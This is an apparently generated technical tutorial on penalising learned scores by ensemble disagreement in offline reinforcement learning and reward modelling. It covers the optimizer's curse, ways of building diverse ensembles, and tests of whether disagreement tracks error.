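# Ensemble disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, and how large a penalty to put on it

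## Why a learned score is lowered where it is uncertain

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, trained separately to make the same prediction. The members tend to agree on inputs that resemble their training data and to differ on inputs that do not, so the standard deviation of their predictions, called disagreement here, gives a rough idea of how far to trust the prediction. When a program picks its actions by a learned score, researchers in reinforcement learning lower the score wherever the members disagree. This is a form of pessimism, which means scoring an option below its best estimate in proportion to how uncertain that estimate is. Someone has to choose how much to lower the score for a given amount of disagreement.

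### The terms, with one example

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions. For example, a hospital program might recommend each patient's daily dose of a drug. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces the subject with a similar case. The state is what the program has on record about the patient that morning, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The action is the dose. A policy is a rule that assigns a dose, or a probability for each dose, to every state. At the end of the day the program receives a reward, a number for how the patient fared. Training aims for the largest total reward over the patient's stay, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every day of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten days from now counts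 as about 0.35 today.

Today's dose also affects the patient next week, so today's reward alone is a poor measure of how good the dose is. A critic, or Q-function, is a network that predicts the total discounted reward from giving a patient a particular dose and then following the policy. Training shifts the policy towards doses that the critic scores highly. Some systems also learn a dynamics model, a network that predicts tomorrow's readings from today's readings and the dose, and use it to train the policy on simulated patients.

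Suppose the program also drafts the letter that the patient takes home. No instrument measures the quality of a letter, but physicians can judge a few thousand drafts. A network trained on their judgements, called a reward model, can then score the rest.

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying any action in the environment. For example, a hospital would not let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but it has years of treatment records in which physicians chose the doses.

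### Choosing the highest score selects for error

Suppose the critic scores ten doses for one patient, and the true value of every dose is 0. Each score is off by independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are unbiased, so the score of any dose chosen in advance is right on average. But the highest of the ten scores averages about 1.5, because it is the one with the largest positive error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, where the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The excess keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly.

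This result holds even if the noise isn't Gaussian and the options aren't equal. Ben-Haim's proof takes two steps. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value, and call an option's estimate minus its true value its error. B's true value is at least W's, so W's error is at least W's estimate minus B's true value. W's estimate is at least B's, so that difference is at least B's error. The noise doesn't affect which option is B, so B's error averages zero, and W's error therefore averages zero or more.

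The size of the excess depends on how close the options are. With three options whose true values lie one noise standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is still 0.54 too high, and at a spacing of three the excess falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their article, which had printed 0.22 for a spacing of one because of a faulty simulation. The effect is therefore more persistent than the article suggested. Errors that the options share matter less, because an error that moves every estimate up or down together doesn't inflate the winner more than the others.

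Gaps in a critic's data can alone cause this overestimate, even without random noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) took ten actions with identical true values and fitted a polynomial to each, using exact values at a handful of states, with a different few states missing for each action. The ten curves differed, and their maximum was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but was less accurate between them.

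In reinforcement learning, the error also spreads to earlier steps. Q-learning, a common training method, sets the target for an action's score to the immediate reward plus the discounted score of the highest-scoring action at the next step. If that next score is too high, part of the error carries over into the current target, and from there into the targets for earlier steps.

Overestimation does not harm the choice among ten equal doses, since all are equally good. The chosen dose just does less well than its score predicted. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that scores that are all too high by the same amount are also harmless, because the ranking and the policy stay the same. The harm comes when some scores are much less certain than others. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. One option always pays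 1/2, and the dataset contains it many times. Another pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 1/4, and the dataset contains it once. If that single trial happened to pay 1, the worse option has a recorded average of 1 and is chosen. The chance of this is 25% with one such rival and about 94% with ten, each tried once. Adding rarely tried options makes a bad choice more likely, because each may score above the best option by luck.

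### Trying the option corrects the score, and a fixed dataset cannot

A program that can act in its environment corrects an overestimate by trying the option, getting a lower reward than it predicted, and lowering its estimate. Exploration methods add a bonus to uncertain options for this reason, since a wrong guess uses up one trial and yields information. In offline learning, the program can't test its overestimates. The critic can score triple the usual dose very highly, and the policy can move towards that dose, with no record in the data to show the mistake. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, say that ordinary algorithms often fail on fixed data because their designers assumed that further interaction would correct the mistakes.

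A policy that only copied the physicians would avoid this problem but give up most of the reason for learning one. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. To improve on the records, a policy has to depart from them somewhere, and wherever it does, it relies on predictions backed by little or no data. One departure also leads to others, because an unusual dose puts the patient in an unusual state, where the next prediction is even less reliable. Levine and colleagues give bounds for a simpler case, in which the training data label the right action at every step. If the learned policy errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner can also gather labels in the states its own policy reaches, the bound grows as Hε. For a thirty-day stay with one decision a day and a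 1% error rate, these bounds are 9 and 0.3 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor.

Online trials only partly correct overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues found large overestimates in a network that was playing Atari games and continually collecting new data, and in some games the scores dropped just as the overestimates set in. They had one network pick the action and a delayed copy of it supply the value, so that an overestimate in the first would not automatically appear in the second. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, report that overestimation persists because the copy still shares many of the original's errors. They instead trained two value functions on separately drawn batches of data, which reduced overestimation further and beat the older method on 47 of 57 games. A second estimate helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's,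 and the same will hold for the members of an ensemble.

### Which uncertainty deserves a penalty

Smith and Winkler advised treating estimates sceptically by mixing them with a prior estimate of each option's value. Done correctly, this removes the bias, but Ben-Haim questions where the prior would come from. The pessimistic method requires only a measure of how uncertain each estimate is, and subtracts a penalty that grows with that measure. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. With two options, and their formula set to fail at most 10% of the time, the penalty is about 1.36 after one trial and 0.14 after a hundred. The lucky option, tried once, drops from 1 to −0.36. The reliable one, if the dataset contains a hundred trials of it, drops only from 0.50 to 0.36, so it now scores higher.

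The penalty is meant to improve the choice between options, not to forecast the winner's value accurately. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, finds that the best correction for selection depends on which of these the decision-maker wants. Penalised scores can be much too low as forecasts and still rank the options well.

Whether uncertainty is a reason to lower the score depends on its kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data does not remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions that both have the possible answers "head" and "tail". One is how a coin will land, and the other is what the Swahili word *kichwa* means. A person may be equally unsure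 of both, but can only look up the answer to the second.

Two patients with identical readings can respond differently to the same dose. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty, and ten thousand more records would not reduce it, though they would give a more precise estimate of the average response. A critic predicts that average, so the penalty should depend on how uncertain the average is. A dose with variable results but a well-established mean is not overrated, and lowering its score would express an aversion to risk. A hospital may well be risk-averse, but accounting for that is a separate decision with its own methods. The two kinds of uncertainty are related, because the more outcomes vary, the more records it takes to estimate their average precisely. If an option gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation of each outcome is 0.43 regardless of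 the number of trials, while the standard error of the recorded average falls from 0.43 after one trial to 0.04 after a hundred.

The line between the two is less firm than the coin and the dictionary suggest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that what counts as reducible depends on what we define as knowledge. If the hospital began to record kidney function, some of the apparently random variation between patients might become predictable. The distinction is clear enough to use for a fixed dataset with fixed columns.

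### The ensemble as a gauge

Counting how often an option has been tried is a useful measure of uncertainty when the same option recurs. It doesn't help with hospital records, where hardly any combination of age, blood pressure, laboratory results and dose occurs twice. A single network's certainty is not a reliable measure either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show images that a network classified wrongly with a certainty above 80%.

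An ensemble is a substitute that needs only a few extra training runs and no change to the network itself. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty in neural networks usually means uncertainty about the parameters after training, and a handful of trained networks is a small sample of the parameter settings that fit the data. The members start from different random weights, and some recipes also vary the data that each one sees. The data force the members to similar answers where records are dense, but little constrains them where records are missing. The ten polynomials of van Hasselt and colleagues can illustrate this, since each is fitted to the same true curve from a sample with different gaps.

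In this example, which uses invented numbers, five critics compare two doses for a patient of a common type. The usual dose appears thousands of times in the records, while triple that dose never appears. The disagreement calculation divides by N, the number of critics; dividing by N minus 1 would give 0.22 and 2.24.

| | Usual dose | Triple dose |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the five members | 6.7, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1, 7.3 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 |
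| Mean | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Disagreement (standard deviation) | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mean minus half the disagreement | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Mean minus the full disagreement | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Lowest member | 6.7 | 5.0 |

The program recommends triple the usual dose when it scores each dose by the plain mean. Two common rules give a more cautious score. One subtracts k standard deviations from the mean, where k is a chosen number called the penalty coefficient. The other, the minimum rule, uses the lowest member's prediction as the score. With the same five predictions, the program recommends the usual dose under the minimum rule or under subtraction with k = 1, but still narrowly favors the triple dose with k = 0.5.

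Disagreement can also be low where the error is high. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count as epistemic both uncertainty about which parameters are best for a given type of model and uncertainty about whether that type of model is right. Five networks of one design sample only the first kind. If the design leads to a mistake, all five may make it, and the penalty will then be close to zero.

Researchers apply the penalty to three kinds of learned model. For a critic, it lowers the predicted total reward of an action. For a dynamics model, it lowers the reward for a simulated step when the networks disagree about the next state. Prudencio and colleagues describe both as standard options in offline reinforcement learning. For a reward model, it lowers the score of a single output, such as one draft of the patient's letter, when the networks trained on the physicians' judgements disagree about how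 good it is.

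## How to build an ensemble whose members disagree where data are missing

Five critics with the same design and starting weights, trained on the same hospital records in the same order, would end up identical. Their disagreement would be zero for every dose, even triple the usual one. The members of an ensemble therefore need differences that shrink where records are dense and remain where records are missing. Researchers have mostly relied on random starting weights, but they have also tried resampled data, fixed random functions and training terms that push the members apart.

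### Random starting weights

Training starts a network at random weights and adjusts them in small steps until its predictions fit the data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained every member of an ensemble on the whole dataset, each from its own random weights and with the records in its own random order. They recommended five members. "Deep ensemble" now usually means an ensemble built this way.

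Training fits every member to the recorded outcomes, but the loss contains no term for a dose that no physician gave. A member's prediction for such a dose depends on its initial weights and on how training on other doses changed them, so it varies between members.

Each member in that paper predicted a mean and a variance for the noise around it. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, treats the first term as aleatoric and the second as epistemic. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve that the spread of ordinary one-output networks is a poor substitute for the total variance. Pessimism needs only the epistemic part, so this doesn't affect it, but it does mean that disagreement is not an error bar for one patient's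 outcome.

According to the review, deep ensembles have beaten approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, but by a smaller margin when each member's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

### Resampled data

The bootstrap, which predates deep learning, gives each ensemble member its own sample of n records, drawn at random with replacement from a dataset of n records. Some records appear several times in a sample and others not at all, and on average a sample contains about 63% of the distinct records. Osband and colleagues adapted the idea to deep Q-learning in 2016 and called the method bootstrapped DQN.

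When there are thousands of similar records, every member's sample contains many of them and the members agree. But if physicians gave a double dose only once, each member's sample has a 63% chance of including that record. With five members, there is about an 89% chance that some samples include it and others don't. The spread of their predictions then shows how much the prediction depends on that one patient.

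Resampling creates less disagreement about a triple dose that never appears in the records. No sample contains that dose, so the members differ there only because they extrapolate from slightly different fits. If every recorded outcome were the same, the outcomes in every sample would be the same too, and resampling would add almost no disagreement.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse, which they attributed to each member losing over a third of the distinct records. Random starting weights and shuffling were enough. The word "bootstrapped" in later papers can therefore mislead, since it doesn't always mean the data were resampled. For example, *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) lists the offline method PBRL (pessimistic bootstrapping) among those whose members differ by their starting weights.

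### Fixed random functions

Osband and colleagues later proposed randomized prior functions, in which each member's prediction is the sum of two networks' outputs. One network keeps its random starting weights, and the other is trained so that the sum fits the data.

Suppose the recorded value of the usual dose is 7, and two critics each add the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed function. Critic A's fixed function gives 1 for the usual dose and 3 for the triple dose, and critic B's gives 2 and −1. To fit the data, A's network has to output 6 for the usual dose and B's has to output 5. If each network gives the same output for the triple dose as for the usual dose, critic A values the triple dose at 9 and critic B values it at 4.

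| | Usual dose | Triple dose |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Critic B | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The critics agree where the data let training cancel the fixed functions, and they differ where data are missing. They differ there even if all recorded outcomes are the same. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains how the method handles noisy outcomes. Each critic trains on outcomes with its own random noise added, and a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its random draw. The method requires evaluating an extra network for every critic.

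### Terms that push members apart

Adding members doesn't always make an ensemble more varied. Yu and colleagues note that large ensembles can collapse into a few groups with similar predictions, and that PBRL and another leading offline method, SAC-N, need between 10 and 50 networks. They train a smaller ensemble with a repulsion term, which penalizes similar values for actions the current policy proposes, some of them outside the data. The ordinary loss still keeps the critics in agreement on recorded actions. EDAC, another offline method, instead trains the members so that their scores rise in different directions, and other researchers give the members different depths or training settings.

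Raising the weight on a repulsion term increases the spread even when the data stay the same, so the same k gives a larger penalty. The term also applies to whatever actions the policy chooses. If the records cover some of those actions well, it adds disagreement that no gap in the data justifies.

### What remains of a member's starting point

For one idealised case, theory gives an exact account of why the differences survive away from the data. The networks have infinitely wide layers and train to convergence on squared error in very small steps. A function called the neural tangent kernel then measures how far a correction at one input carries over to another. In this limit the kernel depends on the architecture and the inputs, but no longer on the random weights, and it stays constant during training. He and colleagues split the trained prediction at a new input x into two parts. In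 simplified notation,

f(x) = w(x)·Y + [f₀(x) − w(x)·f₀(X)].

Y lists the recorded outcomes. The function f₀ is the member before training, so f₀(X) lists its initial predictions for the recorded inputs, and f₀(x) is its initial prediction for x. The kernel gives the weights w(x), one for each record. The first part is the same for every member. The bracket is what remains of the member's starting point, which is its initial prediction for x minus the value that its initial predictions for the recorded inputs imply for x.

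At a recorded input, w(x) puts a weight of 1 on that record and 0 on the others, so the bracket is zero and the members agree. At an input that the kernel links to no record, all the weights are zero and each member keeps its whole initial value. The same arithmetic applies to the two critics in the table if we use their fixed functions as f₀ and set w to 1 at the triple dose. Critic A's remainder is 3 − 1 = 2, critic B's is −1 − 2 = −3, and the part they share is 7.

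The bracket doesn't contain Y, so in this account disagreement depends on where the records lie and not on the outcomes in them. If every reward were ten times larger, the average prediction would be ten times larger too, but the disagreement would stay the same, so a given k would matter a tenth as much. If the initial functions were twice as large, with the same weights w(x), the disagreement would double. The amount that one standard deviation takes off a score therefore partly reflects how someone initialised the networks, which is one reason to doubt that a value of k will carry over from one system to another.

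A critic's training targets are partly its own predictions for the next state. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) extends the account to this case. When each member computes its own targets, the remainders at later states are discounted and carried back into the values of earlier states. The disagreement then reflects missing data later in the patient's stay as well as today.

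Real networks have finite width and their kernels change during training, so the formula is at best an approximation for them. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that a method built on the infinite-width kernel did poorly on a small regression problem, probably for this reason.

### How close the spread comes to a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution over the functions that might be true, and conditions it on the data to get a posterior. A deep ensemble of very wide networks resembles a posterior. Its members are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution over functions that fit the data, and the mean of that distribution equals the posterior mean for a prior whose covariance is the neural tangent kernel. When the outcomes have no noise, the members' spread is zero at the records.

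The spread of a standard deep ensemble differs from that of the Bayesian posterior. One covariance describes the initial functions, and another, the kernel, describes how a correction at one input changes predictions at others, whereas Bayes' rule uses a single covariance for both. He and colleagues trace the difference to the hidden layers. The weights of every layer contribute to the kernel, but the variance of the initial function matches only the last layer's contribution. They add to each member a fixed random function that supplies the missing variance, and in the limit of infinite width the trained members are then exact samples from the posterior. They also prove that the corrected ensemble makes more conservative predictions than a standard one, which is therefore overconfident relative to the posterior.

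Even an exact posterior is unreliable if its prior is poor. Here the prior follows from the network's architecture, and nobody chose it to suit hospital patients.

The same theory links ensembles to random network distillation, which needs less computation. One network trains to imitate a fixed random network on the recorded inputs, and its error on a new input is the measure of uncertainty. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for infinitely wide networks, half of the squared error equals, on average, the variance of a deep ensemble. In their small test with ten training points, the two measures grew closer as the networks got wider. They leave open how the two compare at ordinary widths.

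### Members that share weights

Ten separate networks take ten times the memory and computation of one. Several designs reduce both by having the members share most of their weights.

- A multi-head network has one shared trunk and N small output layers, called heads. Each head is a member.
- A multi-input network changes only the first and last layers. In training, it takes N different records side by side and predicts an outcome for each. To score one dose, it takes N copies of the same input and gives N predictions.
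- A batch ensemble gives each member two short vectors per layer. The member's weight matrix is the shared matrix with every row multiplied by an entry of one vector and every column by an entry of the other. The table formed by multiplying the two vectors has rank one, the simplest kind of matrix, so this is also known as a rank-one design.
- Low-rank adapters, common in work with large language models, add a small correction to a shared matrix instead. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and each member has its own pair.

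A batch ensemble uses much less memory than separate copies of the network. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, so ten separate copies need 655,360, while a batch ensemble of ten needs 70,656.

A shared trunk also limits disagreement. If it turns the triple dose and the usual dose into nearly the same features, every head receives nearly the same input for both, so heads that agree about the usual dose also agree about the triple dose. Separate networks learn their own features, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. Zanger and colleagues show that heads on a shared trunk are statistically independent in the infinite-width limit, but only because networks in that limit don't learn features.

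Batch ensembles performed poorly in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026), which compared image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities. It also tested dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random units.

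| Test images | Separate networks | Dropout | Batch ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

The batch ensemble's disagreement rises on unfamiliar images, by a factor of about five from the first row to the last, compared with seven or eight for separate networks. But its disagreement is far lower in every row, so a k tuned on separate networks would be much too small for it. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the members' weights were almost identical. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that they used smaller networks and shorter training than the original work on batch ensembles, so larger networks may do better.

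The starting values of the vectors may matter too. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, starts a batch ensemble from an already trained model and draws the vectors' entries from a distribution centered on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for the larger ImageNet set. At 0.1, every member begins as a slight variation on the same network.

### A rank-one network for critics

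Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a critic as a batch ensemble. Each entry in a member's vectors starts randomly as 1 or −1. Multiplying the shared weights by these vectors flips the sign of about half the weights, a different half for each member, so the members start out far less alike than they would with entries close to 1. The network computes all N values in one pass, and the lowest is both the training target and the score that the policy maximises. The article has a 2024 *IEEE Access* identifier, and its comparisons date from that year.

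They tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, using three simulated walking robots with five datasets each. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Their method averaged 83.6, compared with 74.4 for PBRL and 71.2 for EDAC with ten members. On one dataset, 1,000 training steps took 17.8 seconds and used 0.97 GB of graphics memory, compared with 103 seconds and 1.8 GB for PBRL.

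These results don't isolate the effect of sharing weights. The method also rewards varied actions, favours actions found in the data and updates the policy only half as often as the critic. It omits two parts of PBRL that take time, the prior functions and the extra sampling of actions outside the data. A fair test would compare it with separate networks trained with the same losses and the same N, but the article doesn't include one. The article examines disagreement directly only in a one-dimensional curve-fitting example, where the spread grows outside the range of the training data.

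Performance also depended heavily on N. Nguyen and colleagues varied it on one dataset for a two-legged walker.

| Members | Score | Average value predicted by the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 300 billion |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 million |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 trillion |

The members clearly differ here, since N would not affect the lowest value if they were identical. But because the score is the lowest value, N sets the amount of pessimism as well as the quality of the ensemble, and training broke down when N was too small or too large. N was chosen by random search between 2 and 20.

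### Choosing a design and a size

With few members, the measured disagreement is unreliable. Zanger and colleagues show that in the wide limit, the variance across N independent members, computed by dividing by N minus 1, follows a scaled chi-squared distribution. This distribution can be used to calculate how far the measured standard deviation may be from its value with infinitely many members.

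| Members | Measured disagreement as a multiple of the true spread, 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 to 2.24 |
| 5 | 0.35 to 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| 20 | 0.68 to 1.31 |
| 64 | 0.83 to 1.17 |

Going from 2 members to 10 helps much more than going from 20 to 64. The table is calculated for independent members, so 64 heads on one trunk may help only as much as a far smaller number of independent members.

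Whether the extra precision improves the policy depends on the task. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw no clear change between 4 and 64 separate critics on the walking robots. In one large maze, where the program has to combine pieces of many recorded routes, the score rose from 46.8 to 72.6, with other settings tuned for each ensemble size. Four separate critics trained at 0.64 times the speed of one, and 64 trained at 0.11 times. Designs whose members share weights were faster. With 64 members, a batch ensemble trained at 0.29 times the speed of one critic, a multi-input network at 0.61 and a multi-head network at 0.88, but all three were unreliable in the mazes.

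A reasonable procedure under a fixed budget follows from this evidence.

1. Train one member and record its time and memory, then work out how many separate networks the budget allows. Training them in parallel saves waiting time but no computation, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, points out.
2. If at least four or five fit, use separate networks, each with its own starting weights and the full dataset. A smaller network that allows five members may be a better use of the budget than a large one that allows two, provided that it still predicts well.
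3. Leave a group of records out, such as all doses above a certain level, and compare the disagreement there with the disagreement on ordinary records. If the two are similar, add fixed random functions first and a repulsion term only if those fail.
4. If separate networks are too expensive, share the early layers and keep as many later layers separate as the budget allows. Train three to five separate networks on a reduced version of the task and check that the shared design shows a similar rise in disagreement on the omitted records. For reward models built on a pretrained language model, the members share their pretraining as well, unless someone pays to repeat it with different random seeds.
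5. Double N and see whether the ranking of the options changes. Stop when it no longer does.
6. Choose k last. Any change to the starting weights, the amount of sharing or the repulsion term changes the size of a standard deviation, and k then needs tuning again. Under the minimum rule, a change in N alone has this effect.

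## How to check that disagreement tracks error

A penalty on disagreement helps only if the predictions with more disagreement are further from the truth. This may not hold even when an ensemble disagrees more on unfamiliar inputs. Checking it requires true values for some of the inputs.

### The part of the error that disagreement measures

Take one dose for one type of patient. Its true average value is t, and a single outcome y is t plus noise. A member's prediction f varies between training runs on the same dataset. Let m be the average prediction over infinitely many runs. The expected squared error of one member is

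E[(y − f)²] = (m − t)² + E[(f − m)²] + E[(y − t)²].

From left to right, the terms are the squared bias, the variance across members and the noise. No cross terms remain because f − m averages to zero over training runs, y − t averages to zero over outcomes, and the two are independent.

Disagreement estimates only the square root of the variance, not the bias or the noise. Bias is a reason for a penalty, but noise isn't, because it is aleatoric. Here the bias includes every error the members share, whether it comes from the network's design or from chance features of the one dataset they all trained on. Training each member on its own resample of the data turns part of the error from those chance features into variance.

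Averaging N independent members divides the variance by N but leaves the bias unchanged. With five members, averaging removes four fifths of the variance, which is the part of the error that disagreement measures, and most of the remaining error may be bias. Disagreement can still be a useful warning, because gaps in the data often cause both variance and bias. How well it tracks error has to be tested for each system.

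### Five members that agree on a wrong value

Suppose physicians often gave a double dose, but only to patients who looked strong to them, and the records don't include that judgment. The double dose then has good recorded outcomes. Five critics value it at 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 for a patient whose other readings are ordinary, but its true average value for such patients is 4.

The five critics' estimates for the double dose have a mean of 9.0 and a disagreement (the standard deviation, dividing by N) of 0.14. Their average squared error is 25.02, of which 25 is squared bias and 0.02 is variance. The usual dose has a mean of 7.0 and a disagreement of 0.2, as in the earlier example. Subtracting k standard deviations gives 9.0 − 0.14k for the double dose and 7.0 − 0.2k for the usual one, so the double dose scores higher at every k, and the gap widens as k grows. It also scores higher under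 the minimum rule, by 8.8 to 6.7. More records of the same kind would make the critics agree more closely on the wrong value.

Members can also agree because the data contain no information about the answer. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where the labels are coin flips. The task is to predict the label in the second, which equals a hidden bit. More data from the first region leave the uncertainty at one full bit, while a single label from the second removes it. Young proves that if every member converges to the best prediction the data allow, which here is 50%, disagreement falls to zero but the bit of uncertainty remains. This result applies to models trained across many datasets. Members that fit one fixed dataset exactly are closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, and for these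 Young finds that disagreement scales with the starting weights, as the theory of wide networks also concludes. The hospital has a similar problem with the triple dose, since more records from physicians who never prescribe it contain no outcomes for it.

### What the tests need

Each test compares the ensemble's mean with the true value on inputs that no member trained on. It should run on both a held-out set, which is a random sample of records put aside before training, and a shifted set, which differs systematically from the training data. The shifted set might contain patients from another hospital, for example, or doses above a certain level.

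| Learned model | True value | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Average readings on the next day | Held-out records, averaged over similar patients |
| Critic | Average total reward if the learned policy makes all later decisions | Trial runs in the environment or in a simulator |
| Reward model | Average judgement of a draft, or how often people prefer it to another draft | Several people judging the same drafts, or a stronger model in their place |

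The critic is the hardest to test because the total reward in a held-out record reflects the physicians' later decisions, not those the learned policy would have made. Without a simulator, a researcher can train a second ensemble to predict total reward under the physicians' policy and test that ensemble instead, but the result is only indirect evidence about the critic in use.

Researchers who use a stronger model in place of people often call it a gold reward model. This model should also label the ensemble members' training data. Otherwise, every difference between its judgements and people's counts as an ensemble error.

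### Rank correlation with the error

One way to check is to rank the inputs by disagreement and by absolute error, then correlate the two rankings. This Spearman correlation is 1 if more disagreement always goes with more error and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Doubling every disagreement doesn't change it, so it can show whether disagreement is informative but not how large the penalty weight k should be.

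The labels must have little noise, because random variation between patients pushes the correlation between disagreement and error towards zero. The correlation also needs to be calculated separately for the held-out and shifted sets. If they are pooled, it can be high just because the shifted set has both more disagreement and more error, even if disagreement doesn't track error within either set.

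The rank correlation between disagreement and absolute error stays below 1 even when disagreement measures uncertainty perfectly, because a very uncertain prediction may turn out right by luck. If errors are Gaussian and disagreement equals their standard deviation exactly, with a value of 1 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half, the correlation is only about 0.35. To find the attainable correlation for a real ensemble, one can draw a random error for each input, using its measured disagreement as the standard deviation, and correlate the absolute values of these simulated errors with disagreement. The ensemble fails the check if its actual correlation is far below this figure, or if the correlation is adequate on held-out data but drops to near zero on shifted data.

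*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) was an early test of whether an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error. Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on a full set of people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then drew the ensemble's training labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities, so that the noise in the labels was known. Each ensemble member was a copy of the same pretrained language model with its own random final layer, trained on its own random half of the data. They measured error as the divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the variance across members was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42.

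The ensemble's average probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated: summaries given a 70% chance of being preferred were preferred about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore pass a calibration test even if disagreement among its members barely predicts where it errs. Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons to train on, and picking those with the most disagreement worked no better than picking at random. They suspect that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model.

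A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because even the highest attainable correlation can be low. The result on choosing comparisons is also evidence of failure, but, as Gleave and Irving acknowledge, the comparisons may all have been about equally informative. They also suggest that thousands of members might be enough, which seems doubtful. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula by which the relative error of the measured variance is already 22% with 42 members. If the members are independent, imprecise measurement therefore explains little of the remaining weakness.

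### Coverage at several values of k

The coverage test measures how often the true value lies above the mean minus k standard deviations. The table gives the share of true values expected above that bound in four cases, assuming Gaussian errors. The five-member column also assumes that the true value is distributed like another member's prediction and that the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by N − 1 rather than N.

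| k | Calibrated | Calibrated, five members | Disagreement half as large as it should be | Shared overestimate of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 66% | 60% | 7% |
| 1 | 84% | 79% | 69% | 16% |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% | 93% | 84% |

The row for k = 0 separates two kinds of failure. If about half of the true values lie above the mean but coverage is low at k = 1 and k = 2, the disagreement is too small, and a larger k corrects for it. If far fewer than half lie above the mean, the members share an overestimate. A larger k can then raise coverage, but only by subtracting more from the prediction for every input, including those the members predict well. A value of k found by trial and error can hide either problem. Hahami and colleagues similarly say that the variance weight may be absorbing miscalibration when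 researchers tune it freely.

Measuring coverage requires true values on the same scale as the predictions, again with little noise. With 400 labelled inputs, measured coverage will usually be within 4 percentage points of a true coverage of 84%. Overall coverage can be right even if disagreement is uninformative, because coverage that is too high on some inputs offsets coverage that is too low on others. It is therefore best to group the inputs by disagreement and check coverage in each group.

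For a reward model trained on comparisons, the test should use the difference between two drafts' scores, or the probability that people prefer one draft to the other. The training loss depends only on score differences, so adding 10 to every score from one ensemble member doesn't change the loss but greatly increases the disagreement. A single draft also has no defined true score.

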